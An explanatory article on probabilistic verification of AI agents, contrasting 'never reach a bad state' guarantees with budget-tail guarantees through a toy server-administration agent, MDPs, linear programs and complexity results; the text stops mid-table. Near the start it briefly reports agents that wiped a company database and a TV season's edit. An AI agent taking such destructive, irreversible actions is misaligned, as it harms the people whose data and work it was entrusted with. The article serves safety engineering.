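# Catastrophe as a bad state and catastrophe as accumulated cost in the verification of AI agents

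## What it means to bound the chance of a catastrophe

Probabilistic verification is a branch of computer science that uses a mathematical model of a system to work out how likely the system is to do something its builders want to rule out. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), picks one action after another, such as a command to run or a payment to send. Many of these actions cannot be undone. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying and checking agents' plans and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a whole task.

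An agent and its surroundings both behave partly at random, so the guarantee to aim for is a bound on the probability of catastrophe, such as at most one run in a thousand. Computing that probability requires first defining which runs count as catastrophic. The bad-state formulation names a set of bad states and requires that the agent rarely enters any of them. The cost-tail formulation adds up the harm over a run and requires that the total rarely exceeds a limit. It is named after the tail, or far end, of the distribution of total harm. The two formulations differ enormously in how much computation it takes to check them, though most people would treat them as the same thing in conversation.

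### An agent that looks after servers

An agent that administers the servers of a small web shop may delete files, including the shop's only backup. It also runs up charges and losses as it works. Agents have already deleted important data by accident. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of television.

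A toy version of the server agent needs only four states. The numbers are invented.

- *Routine*. The agent does a round of maintenance, which costs $10. With probability 0.9 that finishes the job. With probability 0.1 the disk fills up instead.
- *Disk full*. The agent has three ways to make room. It can delete old files, which is free but takes the only backup with it with probability 0.02. It can rent storage for $300. Or it can pause the shop while it compresses files, which loses $100 of sales with probability 0.95 and $2,000 with probability 0.05. If the backup is still there, the agent goes back to *routine*.
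- *Backup gone*. This is the bad state. The job stops here, at no further charge.
- *Finished*. Nothing more happens and nothing more costs money.

A model of this kind is a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state a rule called the policy picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. Verification papers often call the policy a "scheduler" or "strategy". A policy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state. Here a memoryless policy only has to specify what to do about a full disk, so the simplest ones are "always delete", "always rent" and "always pause". Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities.

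An LLM can also fit into this scheme. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, wrote each state out as a prompt, gave it to the LLM and parsed the reply into an action. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always drew the same reply, which makes the LLM a memoryless policy, and passed the resulting Markov chain to an existing verification program. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, instead record an agent's runs, sort what happened into a small number of states, and estimate the transition probabilities by counting. In their household example, the agent went from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 recorded moves, so that transition gets a probability of about 17%. With either method, the verifier's result describes the chain, and it applies to the real agent only as far as the chain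 resembles the agent.

A run is one path through the chain. The accumulated cost of a run, K, is the sum of the non-negative costs along it, and the budget, B, is the limit on K. If the agent rents storage once and then finishes, K is $10 + $300 + $10 = $320. K has a definite value only if the run ends. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014), the main source for the hardness of budget questions, therefore assumes that every policy reaches the final state almost surely, meaning with probability 1. The server model satisfies this assumption because each round of routine work has a 90% chance of finishing the job.

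### Four requirements

There are at least four things a safety engineer could demand of this agent:

- P(reach bad) ≤ ε: the probability of ever entering a bad state is at most ε.
- P(K > B) ≤ ε: the probability that the accumulated cost exceeds the budget is at most ε.
- E[K] ≤ b: the accumulated cost, averaged over all runs, is at most b.
- Var(K) ≤ v: the variance of the accumulated cost, its mean squared distance from its own average, is at most v.

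With a budget of $1,000, the three simple policies come out like this:

| Policy | P(reach bad) | P(K > $1,000) | E[K] | Var(K), in squared dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always delete | 0.22% | under 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | $11.09 | 12 |
| Always rent | 0 | 0.01% | $44.44 | 11,864 |
| Always pause | 0 | 0.55% | $32.78 | 24,241 |

(The renting row is easy to check by hand. If the disk fills N times, K is 10 + 310N, which first passes $1,000 at N = 4, and four full disks in a row have probability 0.1⁴.)

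When ε is 0.1%, the bad-state requirement rejects only "always delete". It does not limit spending, so an agent that spends a million dollars and keeps the backup passes.

The cost-tail requirement, at the same ε, rejects only "always pause". It permits any mixture of small and large losses whose total stays within $1,000, and in the remaining 0.1% of runs it permits any excess, since $1,001 and $1,000,000 count the same. "Always delete" passes because losing the backup costs nothing in this model. An engineer can fix that by pricing the backup above $1,000. Each loss of the backup then exceeds the budget by itself, and the tail probability of "always delete" rises to 0.22%. Expressing a bad state as a cost is therefore easy, but the reverse is harder.

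A limit on the average cost permits rare disasters as long as ordinary runs cost little enough to keep the average under the limit. With b = $40, "always pause" passes and "always rent" fails, although pausing breaks the $1,000 budget about 55 times as often. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives the example of a commuter choosing how to travel. Driving has the shortest average journey, at 33 minutes, but takes 71 in heavy traffic. The train is the better choice for a commuter who wants to arrive within 40 minutes with 95% probability, because it does so in 99% of runs. Haase and Kiefer make the same point by comparing a bus that saves time on average with a walk that never makes anyone late.

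The variance limit controls only the spread of costs, so a policy that loses exactly $5,000 in every run has zero variance and passes for any v. Unusually cheap runs raise the variance just as unusually expensive ones do, which is odd for a measure of danger. The limit makes sense mainly alongside a limit on the average cost.

### One policy, every policy, some policy

Each of the four requirements leaves open whose behaviour it constrains.

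When the company is deciding whether to switch on a particular agent, the policy is fixed and the model is a Markov chain, so the company can compute one number and compare it with the limit. Gross and colleagues do this for LLMs, and their sample question is whether the agent reaches an unsafe state with probability below 0.1. The answer holds only for that agent and no longer applies if the underlying LLM is updated.

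A company that expects to change its agent often, or doesn't trust it, may prefer to ask whether every policy is safe. To answer this, it finds the worst policy and checks that it stays within the limit. A yes depends only on the permissions and the assigned costs, so the company doesn't need to know anything about the agent, and the answer still holds if the agent changes. In the server model, the answer for the backup is no at ε = 0.1%, because an agent is free to choose "always delete". If the company withdraws the permission to delete, the answer becomes yes.

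For budgets, Haase and Kiefer give a formula for a B that every policy respects with a chosen probability τ below 1. It uses the number of states |Q|, the largest single cost k_max and the smallest non-zero probability p_min:

B = k_max · |Q| · (−ln(1 − τ) / p_min^|Q| + 1), up to rounding.

The formula works because, from any state, some path of at most |Q| steps ends the run. Every block of |Q| steps therefore has probability at least p_min^|Q| of finishing the run, and enough blocks make the chance of an unfinished run as small as required. The formula is quick to evaluate but greatly overestimates the budget needed. For the server agent at τ = 99.9%, it gives about $345 billion, when $2,500 is enough for every policy. The paper uses the formula's result as the starting point in a search for the smallest sufficient budget.

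A designer usually also wants to know whether some policy makes the system safe. Here "always rent" does, even if the designer wants to meet both the bad-state and the cost-tail requirement at ε = 0.1%. For budgets, though, the search has to go beyond memoryless policies on the four states, because a policy that takes into account the amount already spent can do better. With deletion excluded, for example, an agent that rents the first two times the disk fills and pauses from the third time on has a 0.0056% chance of exceeding $1,000, a little over half that of "always rent". After two rentals, a third would use up so much of the budget that the next full disk is certain to exceed it, whereas a pause will probably cost only $100. For the bad-state requirement, a memoryless policy is always among the best.

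The questions about every policy and about some policy are closely related. If not every policy is safe, some policy exceeds the limit. A method that can search for the best policy can usually search for the worst one too.

### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory measures how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the length n of its input, here the number of symbols needed to write down the model, the budget and ε. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, as opposed to 2ⁿ. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm, and theorists use membership in P as a rough test of whether a problem is tractable.

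NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can take a very long time but checking a completed one takes seconds.

PP is less familiar and matters more for budgets. A problem is in PP if a polynomial-time program that flips coins can settle it by majority vote, outputting "yes" in at least half of its possible runs exactly when "yes" is correct. Simulation can't reliably settle such a problem, because the majority may be extremely thin. If 50% of runs output "yes" in one case and a tiny fraction less than 50% do in another, no feasible number of trials will separate the two. In effect, a PP problem requires an exact count of possibilities.

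PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to a polynomial in the input length. Each class in the sequence P, NP, PP, PSPACE, EXP contains the ones before it.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for it.

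How much a hardness result proves depends on the complexity class. EXP is provably larger than P, so an EXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Hardness for NP, PP or PSPACE is strong evidence that a problem has no such algorithm, but not proof. In a post of 3 December, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that P versus NP is still open, that he believes the two classes differ, and that he expects no proof in his lifetime. Scott Aaronson, whom Basu and Sabin quote, feels that a proof is near. It is also unknown whether exact counting can be done in polynomial time. In November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it does not settle P versus NP itself.

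An NP-hard problem also doesn't necessarily need time 2ⁿ. Many researchers assumed something close to that, called the exponential-time hypothesis, until OpenAI refuted it in October. The new algorithm, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), solves a central NP-complete problem faster than 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0, but its running time is still very far from polynomial.

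### Where the budget question parts company

Haase and Kiefer introduce the budget question with an easier one, whether a traveller can get from Copenhagen to Kyoto in under 15 hours. With fixed travel times this is a shortest-path problem, which polynomial-time algorithms have solved for decades. They then add a 10% risk of an hour's delay in Singapore and ask for a plan that stays under 15 hours with probability above 0.9. Their other example is a research project in which hiring, travel and equipment all cost money and have uncertain results, and the investigators want to stay on budget with probability at least 0.85.

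One shortcut is to minimize the average cost. This takes polynomial time, but it is a different problem from bounding the chance of going over budget, as the commuter example shows. Another is to add the running total to the state and treat "over budget" as a bad state. In the taxi task in Gross and colleagues' experiments, for example, the state includes the fuel level, and the requirement concerns the probability of running out. This works well when the tank holds few units, but tracking money can make the model very large. Although a budget of $1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, a model that tracks every whole-dollar total up to that amount may need a million copies of each original state, and each additional digit multiplies the number of copies by ten.

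If a model explicitly lists all its states, actions, probabilities and costs, with the numbers in ordinary digits, polynomial time is enough to compute the probability of reaching a bad state, both for a fixed policy and for the best or worst one. The same is true of the expected cost. But Haase and Kiefer proved that comparing the probability of exceeding a budget with a threshold is PP-complete, even when the policy is fixed and the model has no loops. With loops, the fixed-policy problem is still in PSPACE. If the policy is not fixed, deciding whether some policy meets the threshold is PSPACE-complete without loops and EXP-complete with them. Variance is easy to compute for a fixed policy, but choosing a policy under a limit on variance is hard.

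## Computing the probability of reaching a bad state

A company that has settled on one agent needs to use its model to compute the probability that a run ever enters a bad state. Infinitely many paths of different lengths lead to a bad state, so nobody can list them all and add up their probabilities. The standard method instead solves a system of linear equations, one for each state.

A chain with four states is enough to show how this works. The numbers are again invented.

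- *Working*. At each step the agent carries on working with probability 0.70, finishes with probability 0.29, and gets into a risky situation, such as having to edit a live database, with probability 0.01.
- *Risky*. With probability 0.80 the agent comes through and goes back to *working*. With probability 0.20 it ends up in *bad*.
- *Bad* and *finished*. The run stays where it is forever.

### One equation per state

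Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching *bad* from state s. Clearly x(bad) = 1. From any other state the agent takes one step and then has whatever chance of catastrophe the next state carries, so x(s) is the average of the values of the next states, weighted by the transition probabilities:

x(working) = 0.70·x(working) + 0.29·x(finished) + 0.01·x(risky)

x(risky) = 0.80·x(working) + 0.20

x(finished) = x(finished)

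The last equation is true of any number, so the system has more than one solution. Setting every value to 1, for example, solves it, and the agent then appears certain to reach *bad*. The true probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution, as Etessami explains in *Analysis of Probabilistic Processes and Automata Theory*. The easy way to get that solution is to find the states that cannot reach *bad* and set them to 0 before solving. A search backwards from *bad* finds *risky*, then *working*, and then nothing more, so *finished* gets 0. The search needs only the transitions, not their probabilities.

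With x(finished) = 0, the first equation becomes x(risky) = 30·x(working). Putting that into the second gives 30·x(working) = 0.80·x(working) + 0.20, so x(working) = 0.20/29.2 = 1/146, or about 0.7%. From *risky* the probability is 30/146, about 20.5%. It is slightly above 20% because an agent that comes through once can get into trouble again later. (The 0.22% for "always delete" in the server model comes from the same calculation.)

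Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), proved that the equations have exactly one solution once the states that cannot reach a bad state are set to zero. Suppose there were two solutions, and let d be their difference. Both solve the same equations, so d = T·d, where T holds the transition probabilities among the states whose values are still unknown. Applying this k times gives d = Tᵏ·d. The entries of Tᵏ are the probabilities of still being among those states after k steps. A run leaves those states with probability 1, so the entries shrink to zero as k grows, and d must be zero.

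All this takes a modest amount of computation. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, solves n equations in roughly n³ arithmetic operations.

### Adding a choice

Suppose the agent in *risky* can either take the original action, "proceed", or ask a person for approval, and that the person catches most mistakes. Asking leads back to *working* with probability 0.95 and to *bad* with probability 0.05. If the agent always asks, the second equation becomes x(risky) = 0.95·x(working) + 0.05, and x(working) falls to 1/581, about 0.17%. Asking divides the probability of moving directly from *risky* to *bad* by four, but it divides the probability of reaching *bad* during the whole run by slightly less than four, because an agent that survives more often also returns to *working* more often and meets more risky situations.

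Besides always proceeding or always asking, the agent could ask the first three times and then stop, or decide by tossing a coin. To find the highest and lowest probabilities over all such policies, verifiers use a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give one program for the maximum and one for the minimum in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. In both, P(s, a, t) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state t.

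**Highest probability.** Minimize the sum of all x(s), subject to:

- x(s) = 1 for every bad state
- x(s) = 0 for every state from which no policy can reach a bad state
- x(s) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t)·x(t) for every other state s and every action a available there

**Lowest probability.** Maximize the sum of all x(s), subject to:

- x(s) = 1 for every bad state
- x(s) = 0 for every state from which some policy avoids the bad states with probability 1
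- x(s) ≤ Σₜ P(s, a, t)·x(t) for every other state s and every action a available there

Minimization gives the highest probability because the inequalities force x(s) to be at least as large as the probability under any policy. Every x that satisfies them is therefore an upper bound, and the smallest one is exact. For the example, the first program gives 1/146 and the second 1/581.

A safety reviewer who doesn't trust the solver can check its bound by hand, without knowing how the values were found. With x(working) = 0.01 and x(risky) = 0.25, the reviewer checks three inequalities: 0.01 ≥ 0.70·0.01 + 0.01·0.25 = 0.0095, 0.25 ≥ 0.80·0.01 + 0.20 = 0.208, and 0.25 ≥ 0.95·0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595. All three hold, so no policy has more than a 1% chance of catastrophe from *working*.

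### Why the lowest probability needs the zero states first

The first program would still work without its second line, as long as every x(s) is required to be nonnegative. Minimizing lowers each x(s) as far as the constraints allow, which is zero for the zero states.

The second program instead makes the values as large as its inequalities allow. Suppose the agent has a third action in *risky*, "wait", which leaves it in *risky*. An agent that waits forever never reaches *bad*, so the lowest probability is now 0. But the inequality for waiting is x(risky) ≤ x(risky), which restricts nothing, so a program that fixed only *finished* at 0 would still return 1/581.

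The remedy is another search on the graph. Start with the set of bad states, and keep adding any state in which every action has some chance of leading into the set. Whatever remains outside at the end is a zero state. In the example *risky* stays outside because of "wait", and *working* stays outside because it can lead only to itself, *risky* and *finished*. Both therefore get 0, which is correct. (An agent that waits forever is of course no use to anyone, but the bad-state formulation doesn't require the job to get done.)

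### Why memory doesn't help

The highest and lowest probabilities are both achieved by memoryless deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. This is because the past doesn't affect what can still go wrong. The transition probabilities from *risky* are the same on every visit, so the most dangerous action is too. Choosing randomly between two actions gives a weighted average of their values, which can't be higher than the larger or lower than the smaller. An agent that asks three times and then stops asking therefore has a probability between 1/581 and 1/146.

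Extracting a policy that achieves the maximum probability from the values takes some care. With "wait" available, x(risky) = 30/146 satisfies the equations for both "proceed" and "wait", since waiting leaves the value unchanged. The two actions look equally dangerous, but a policy that always picks "wait" never reaches *bad*. When actions tie, the verifier has to pick one that makes progress towards the bad state. Forejt and colleagues' version of the algorithm does this by changing a state's action only when the new one is strictly better.

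Considering only memoryless policies reduces the search from infinitely many policies to finitely many, but the number can still be large. *Exploiting Adjoints in Property Directed Reachability Analysis* (2023), which defines the problem by a set of bad states and a threshold that every policy must respect, notes that the number of memoryless policies can grow exponentially. A model with 50 states and two actions in each has about 10¹⁵ of them. The linear program for the same model needs only 100 inequalities, one for each state-action pair.

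Small changes to the requirement can bring memory back:

- A company might ask for the probability of catastrophe among only those runs in which no alarm went off. Maximizing a conditional probability like this can require a policy with memory, as *noDice* (2026) points out.
- It might ask for a policy under which two outcomes are exactly equally likely. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) gives examples where only a policy with memory or randomness will do, and proves that the search is NP-hard if the policy has to be memoryless and deterministic.
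- It might set several requirements at once. If an agent can serve only one of two customers, and each must get served in at least half of all runs, the agent has to toss a coin. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, show that finding a policy that reaches several targets, each with its own required probability, is PSPACE-hard, although for a fixed number of targets the time stays polynomial in the size of the model.

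The last difficulty arises only when the company wants to know whether some policy meets all the requirements. If every policy has to meet them, the company can check each requirement with a separate linear program.

### The answer is a short fraction

Polynomial time would be impossible if the answer itself took exponentially many digits to write down. It doesn't, even when the model's probabilities are in binary. To see why, clear the decimals from the two equations for "always proceed":

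30·x(working) − x(risky) = 0

−4·x(working) + 5·x(risky) = 1

Cramer's rule, a formula from linear algebra, gives each unknown as a ratio of two determinants. The denominator here is 30·5 − 1·4 = 146. For "always ask", the second equation becomes −19·x(working) + 20·x(risky) = 1, and the denominator is 30·20 − 1·19 = 581. With n states, the determinant is a sum of n! products of n coefficients each. The determinant can be enormous, but its number of digits grows only a little faster than n times the number of digits in the coefficients.

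*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) gives a precise version of this: for every memoryless deterministic policy, the length of the fractions is at most a cubic polynomial in the size of the model. Some policy of this kind always attains the highest probability, and some policy of this kind attains the lowest, so both probabilities are short fractions too, and a program can compare them with ε exactly. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the whole computation also takes polynomial time, which *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes as well known.

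This matters for safety because the equations account for rare transitions that testing would probably miss. A transition with probability 10⁻¹² adds only a dozen or so digits to the model, and the equations handle it like any other, but a tester would need to run the agent about a trillion times to see it happen once.

### What verifiers run in practice

Linear programs give exact answers, but Forejt and colleagues report that typical verification models are too large for them. Most tools instead use value iteration, which starts with 1 for the bad states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly recomputes each state's value from its neighbours' current values. After k rounds, x(s) is the probability of reaching a bad state from s within k steps. In the four-state chain under "always proceed", the value for *working* is 0.2% after two rounds and 0.34% after three, and it approaches 0.68% with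 further rounds.

In Forejt and colleagues' benchmarks, value iteration took 16.6 seconds for a network protocol with 1.87 million states. It took more than six minutes for a consensus protocol with less than a tenth as many states, because that model needed about 70,000 rounds, compared with 345 for the network protocol.

The method approaches the answer from below, so stopping early makes the agent look safer than it is. A common rule is to stop when no value changes by more than some small amount, such as 10⁻⁶, but that doesn't guarantee an answer within 10⁻⁶ of the truth. Etessami describes a chain of n states in which each step moves forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start. The last state is the target, and every run eventually reaches it, so the probability is 1. With 20 states, the rule stops the computation after 20 rounds with an answer of about 0.000003.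 A tool that first searches the graph for states with probability 1 would avoid this error, but not in a variant where each visit to the start has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the run safely and the true probability is still above 99.9%.

Policy iteration instead solves the linear equations for one policy, switches to a strictly more dangerous action wherever there is one, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Starting from "always ask", it switches once, to the more dangerous "proceed", and stops at a probability of 1/146. In Forejt and colleagues' benchmarks, it never examined more than 52 policies, but it was no faster overall than the best version of value iteration.

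### Rules about the order of events

Many safety rules concern a sequence of events, so no single state breaks them. One example from Forejt and colleagues is that component B should rarely fail before component A. Some of these rules can be checked with a small edit to the model. Once A has failed first, the run can no longer break the rule, so the verifier turns every state in which only A has failed into a dead end and computes the probability of reaching a state in which B has failed. The same method works for "Never delete anything before making a backup", where the dead ends are the states in which a backup has been made before any deletion.

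A rule like "every payment needs its own approval" takes more, because the model has to keep track of whether there is an unused approval. A monitor automaton does this. It is a small machine that reads the run as it happens and has only a few states of its own:

| Monitor state | After an approval | After a payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No approval in hand | Approval in hand | Violated |
| Approval in hand | Approval in hand | No approval in hand |
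| Violated | Violated | Violated |

The verifier then builds a product model, whose states are pairs of an agent state and a monitor state. The transition probabilities stay the same because the monitor doesn't affect the agent. The verifier treats every pair containing "violated" as bad and runs the same computation as before, on a model at most three times as large as the original. The best policy is memoryless on the pairs, so the agent has to remember the monitor's state but nothing else about the past.

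Suppose the agent may enter *risky* at most once per run, and the monitor counts entries up to two. From work, the agent eventually enters *risky* with probability 0.01/0.30 = 1/30. If it always proceeds, it returns to work from *risky* with probability 0.80, so the probability of a second entry is 1/30 · 0.80 · 1/30 = 1/1,125, or about 0.09%. If it always asks for approval, the probability of returning to work is 0.95, and the probability of a second entry rises to about 0.11%. Asking therefore makes the agent less likely to reach *bad* but more likely to break this rule, because it returns to work more often.

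When there are many rules, the state counts of their monitors multiply, so ten independent two-state monitors can make the combined model up to 1,024 times as large as the original. Writing the rules as formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about "always", "until" and "next", can require even more computation. For a fixed policy, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis compute the exact probability that a run satisfies such a formula in time polynomial in the size of the chain and exponential in the size of the formula. They consider this acceptable because programs tend to be large and specifications short.

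Their method for chains uses no monitor. It removes one temporal operator at a time and splits each undecided state into two copies, one for runs that will satisfy that part of the formula and one for runs that won't. The transition probabilities in each copy come from the x values. Applied to the four-state chain, the method shows that about 97% of the runs that end in *bad* under "always proceed" enter *risky* only once. Few of these catastrophes come after a near miss, so a company that waits for near misses before it steps in would prevent hardly any of them.

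For MDPs, the 1995 paper only shows how to decide whether a formula holds with probability 1 under every policy. *Markov Decision Processes and Regular Events* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1990; journal version 1998) gives the method for computing the best and worst probabilities. The linear programs and the optimality of memoryless policies are part of the general theory of MDPs, and Etessami refers readers to a standard textbook for them.

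### Limiting the cost of a single step

Some requirements about money also reduce to reaching a bad state, such as the requirement that the agent rarely take any single step that costs more than c. In *Percentile Queries*, Randour and colleagues call the largest cost of any one step in a run its sup payoff, short for supremum, so the requirement is P(sup > c) ≤ ε. To check it, the verifier redirects every step that costs more than c to a new bad state and computes the probability of reaching that state. It compares each listed cost with c once, so a larger c makes the numbers longer but adds no states.

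In the server model with c = $500, only the $2,000 loss from pausing the shop exceeds the limit. Under "always pause", the probability of suffering that loss is 0.55%. This matches the probability of exceeding the $1,000 budget to two decimals, because nearly every run that exceeds the budget does so through one big loss. "Always rent" never loses more than $300 in a single step, so its probability of a loss over the limit is zero, although it exceeds the budget in 0.01% of runs. The probability would also be zero for an agent that lost $400 a thousand times, because each loss is compared with the limit separately.

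A limit on single steps is therefore a sensible requirement when the worry is one large, irreversible loss, but not when it is many small ones. It also takes far less computation to check than a budget. Randour and colleagues list a single requirement on the sup payoff as solvable in polynomial time, even when the numbers are written in binary.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The computation takes time polynomial in the number of listed states. A model described by 30 yes-or-no variables can have over a billion states, so the computation can take very long even when the model's description is short.

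The answer is also only as accurate as the model. Suppose the company got the 1% chance of entering *risky* by counting 5 such moves among 500 recorded steps from *working*. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If the chance of staying in *working* remains 0.70, the probability of catastrophe under "always proceed" could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.6%. An exact fraction such as 1/146 does not show this uncertainty. Badings (2025) writes that uncertain transition probabilities make many existing algorithms inapplicable, and develops methods that either guard against the worst case within a set of possible values or treat the values as random. Uncertainty can also lead to a worse choice of policy, because the usual methods tailor a policy to the precise probabilities in the model, as Randour and colleagues warn in their work on the shortest-path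 problem. None of these methods accounts for a bad state that the modeller left out.

Finally, the linear programs assume that the policy has full information about the current state. If it has only partial information, several verification problems become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them in every case.

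## Tracking the running cost in the state

In the server model, *disk full* is a single state, whether the agent has spent $10 or $940. Renting storage is safe after spending $10 but breaks the $1,000 budget after spending $940. No set of states in that model represents being over budget, so there is no set of bad states to give the linear programs. State augmentation solves this by making the running cost part of the state. It resembles the monitor for approvals, except that the monitor is now a counter and may have very many states.

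### Building the augmented model

Let Q be the set of states, |Q| their number, and B the budget, and suppose all costs are non-negative whole numbers. The construction goes as follows:

1. For every state q and every total c from 0 to B, create a state (q, c), which means that the agent is in q and has spent c. For every q, also create a state (q, exceeded).
2. Start in the original initial state with a total of 0.
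3. Wherever an action in the original model leads from q to r with probability p and cost k, let the same action lead from (q, c) to (r, c + k) with probability p. If c + k is more than B, let it lead to (r, exceeded) instead.
4. Let every transition from an "exceeded" state lead to another "exceeded" state.
5. Declare all "exceeded" states bad, and ignore the costs from now on.

P(K > B) in the original model is then P(reach bad) in the augmented one.

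There are B + 1 totals from 0 to B, plus the value "exceeded", so the augmented model has |Q| × (B + 2) states. All costs in the server model are multiples of $10, so we can count in units of $10. The budget is then 100 units, and the model has 4 × 102 = 408 states. Most of these states are unreachable. Under "always rent", the agent can be in *routine* with $0, $310, $620 or $930 spent, and in *disk full* or *finished* with $10, $320, $630 or $940 spent. From its fourth full disk it can only move to "exceeded", so the probability of exceeding the budget is 0.01%, as before.

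The model doesn't need to track totals above B separately. Costs are never negative, so a total that exceeds B stays above it, and the size of the excess doesn't matter. Without this cut-off, the model would need a state for every possible total, and the server agent has infinitely many. Negative costs would break this argument, because an agent could go over budget and come back. Randour and colleagues prove that when costs can be both positive and negative, it is undecidable whether some policy meets several budget requirements.

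The probability that the total cost exceeds B in the original model equals the probability of entering an "exceeded" state in the augmented model. The running cost depends only on what has happened so far, so writing the current total next to each state turns every run of the original model into one run of the augmented model. Both runs have the same transition probabilities at every step, and the original run costs more than B exactly when the augmented run enters an "exceeded" state.

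A memoryless policy on the pairs (q, c) corresponds to a policy for the original model that chooses each action based on the current state and the running cost. Some memoryless policy is always among the best at avoiding bad states, so an optimal policy for staying within a budget needs only these two values, not when or how the cost built up.

The linear programs then take time polynomial in B and |Q|. Haase and Kiefer call this pseudo-polynomial time, because it is polynomial in the value of B but not in its number of digits. They also note that the same counter handles any combination of limits on the total, such as "at least 200 and at most 1,000", if it counts up to the largest limit.

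### The agent needs the counter too

Haase and Kiefer give a small example in which the running cost changes what the agent should do. The budget is 5. The first step costs 1 or 3, each with probability 1/2. The agent then chooses between an action that always costs 3 and one that costs 1 or 6, each with probability 1/2.

| Cost of the first step | Total after the sure 3 | Total after the gamble |
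| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 (within budget) | 7 or 2 (within budget half the time) |
| 3 | 6 (over budget) | 9 or 4 (within budget half the time) |

An agent that tracks the running cost chooses the action with a certain cost of 3 after a low-cost first step and the gamble after a high-cost one. It stays within budget with probability 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4.

An agent without access to the running cost has to treat both cases alike. If it always takes the sure cost of 3, it stays within budget only when the first step had the lower cost, which happens with probability 1/2. Always gambling, or tossing a coin between the two options, also keeps it within budget with probability 1/2.

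Haase and Kiefer remark that this may be counter-intuitive, since one would expect a good policy to prefer small costs. The gamble costs 3.5 on average, so an agent that minimizes its average cost never takes it. But after a first step that costs 3, the sure option is certain to exceed the budget, while the gamble has a chance of staying within it.

A company therefore has to give the running total to the agent as well as the verifier. If an LLM agent receives each state as a prompt, like the ones Gross and colleagues tested, the prompt has to include the amount spent or the amount left. If the verifier finds that some policy stays within budget with probability 3/4, but the company deploys an agent that isn't given the total, the actual probability of staying within budget is at most 1/2.

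The augmented model is still useful for checking this kind of agent. The verifier assigns the agent the same action in (q, c) for every c and computes the probability as usual. A check over every policy also remains valid, but it may be too pessimistic. The worst policy in the example takes the gamble after a low-cost first step and the sure cost of 3 after a high-cost one, which breaks the budget with probability 3/4. An agent that can't see the total can't do that badly, but the linear program can't exclude policies that depend on the total.

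### Several budgets at once

Suppose the server agent is also limited to 60 minutes of downtime and 20 emails to customers. Each budget needs its own counter, and each counter multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take. With money counted in units of $10, the model grows from 4 states to 4 × 102 × 62 × 22 = 556,512.

If the company wants a single overall probability for the agent staying within all three budgets, it can label a state bad if any counter shows "exceeded". This requires solving one linear program on the larger model.

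Each budget may instead have its own required probability. Randour and colleagues call this a percentile query. In one of their examples, a policy must arrive on time in 95% of runs and keep fuel consumption below a limit in half of them. Late arrivals and excess fuel use can occur in different runs, so a policy that meets both requirements may still break at least one limit in up to 55% of runs. Each counter also has to keep running after another passes its limit, because a run that has used too much fuel can still arrive on time.

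Their algorithm for such queries takes time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in the size of the query, which includes the number of limits and the number of digits in each. They consider this promising because queries are typically small and models can be very large. That is reasonable for a query with two or three small limits, but less so when the limits are large.

Several limits on the same cost take much less computation than limits on different costs. A company might require the agent to spend at most $100 in half of all runs and at most $1,000 in 99.9% of them. One counter that goes up to $1,000 covers both limits.

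### One level at a time

A verifier doesn't have to store the whole augmented model. Because the running cost never falls, the probabilities at each total depend only on those at the same or higher totals. The verifier can therefore start at the budget and work down to zero, discarding the results for totals it no longer needs.

The server model shows how this goes. Exclude deletion, and let V(c) be the lowest possible probability of exceeding $1,000 when the disk has just filled up and the agent has spent c. Renting leads to the next full disk with probability 0.1, at a total of c + 310. Pausing breaks the budget at once with probability 0.05, and otherwise leads to the next full disk with probability 0.1, at c + 110. So, as long as neither new total is above $1,000,

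V(c) = min{0.1·V(c + 310), 0.05 + 0.095·V(c + 110)}.

An option whose new total is above $1,000 is certain to break the budget. Working down from the top gives:

| Spent when the disk fills | Chance of exceeding if the agent rents | Chance if it pauses | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $960 | 100% | 100% | neither |
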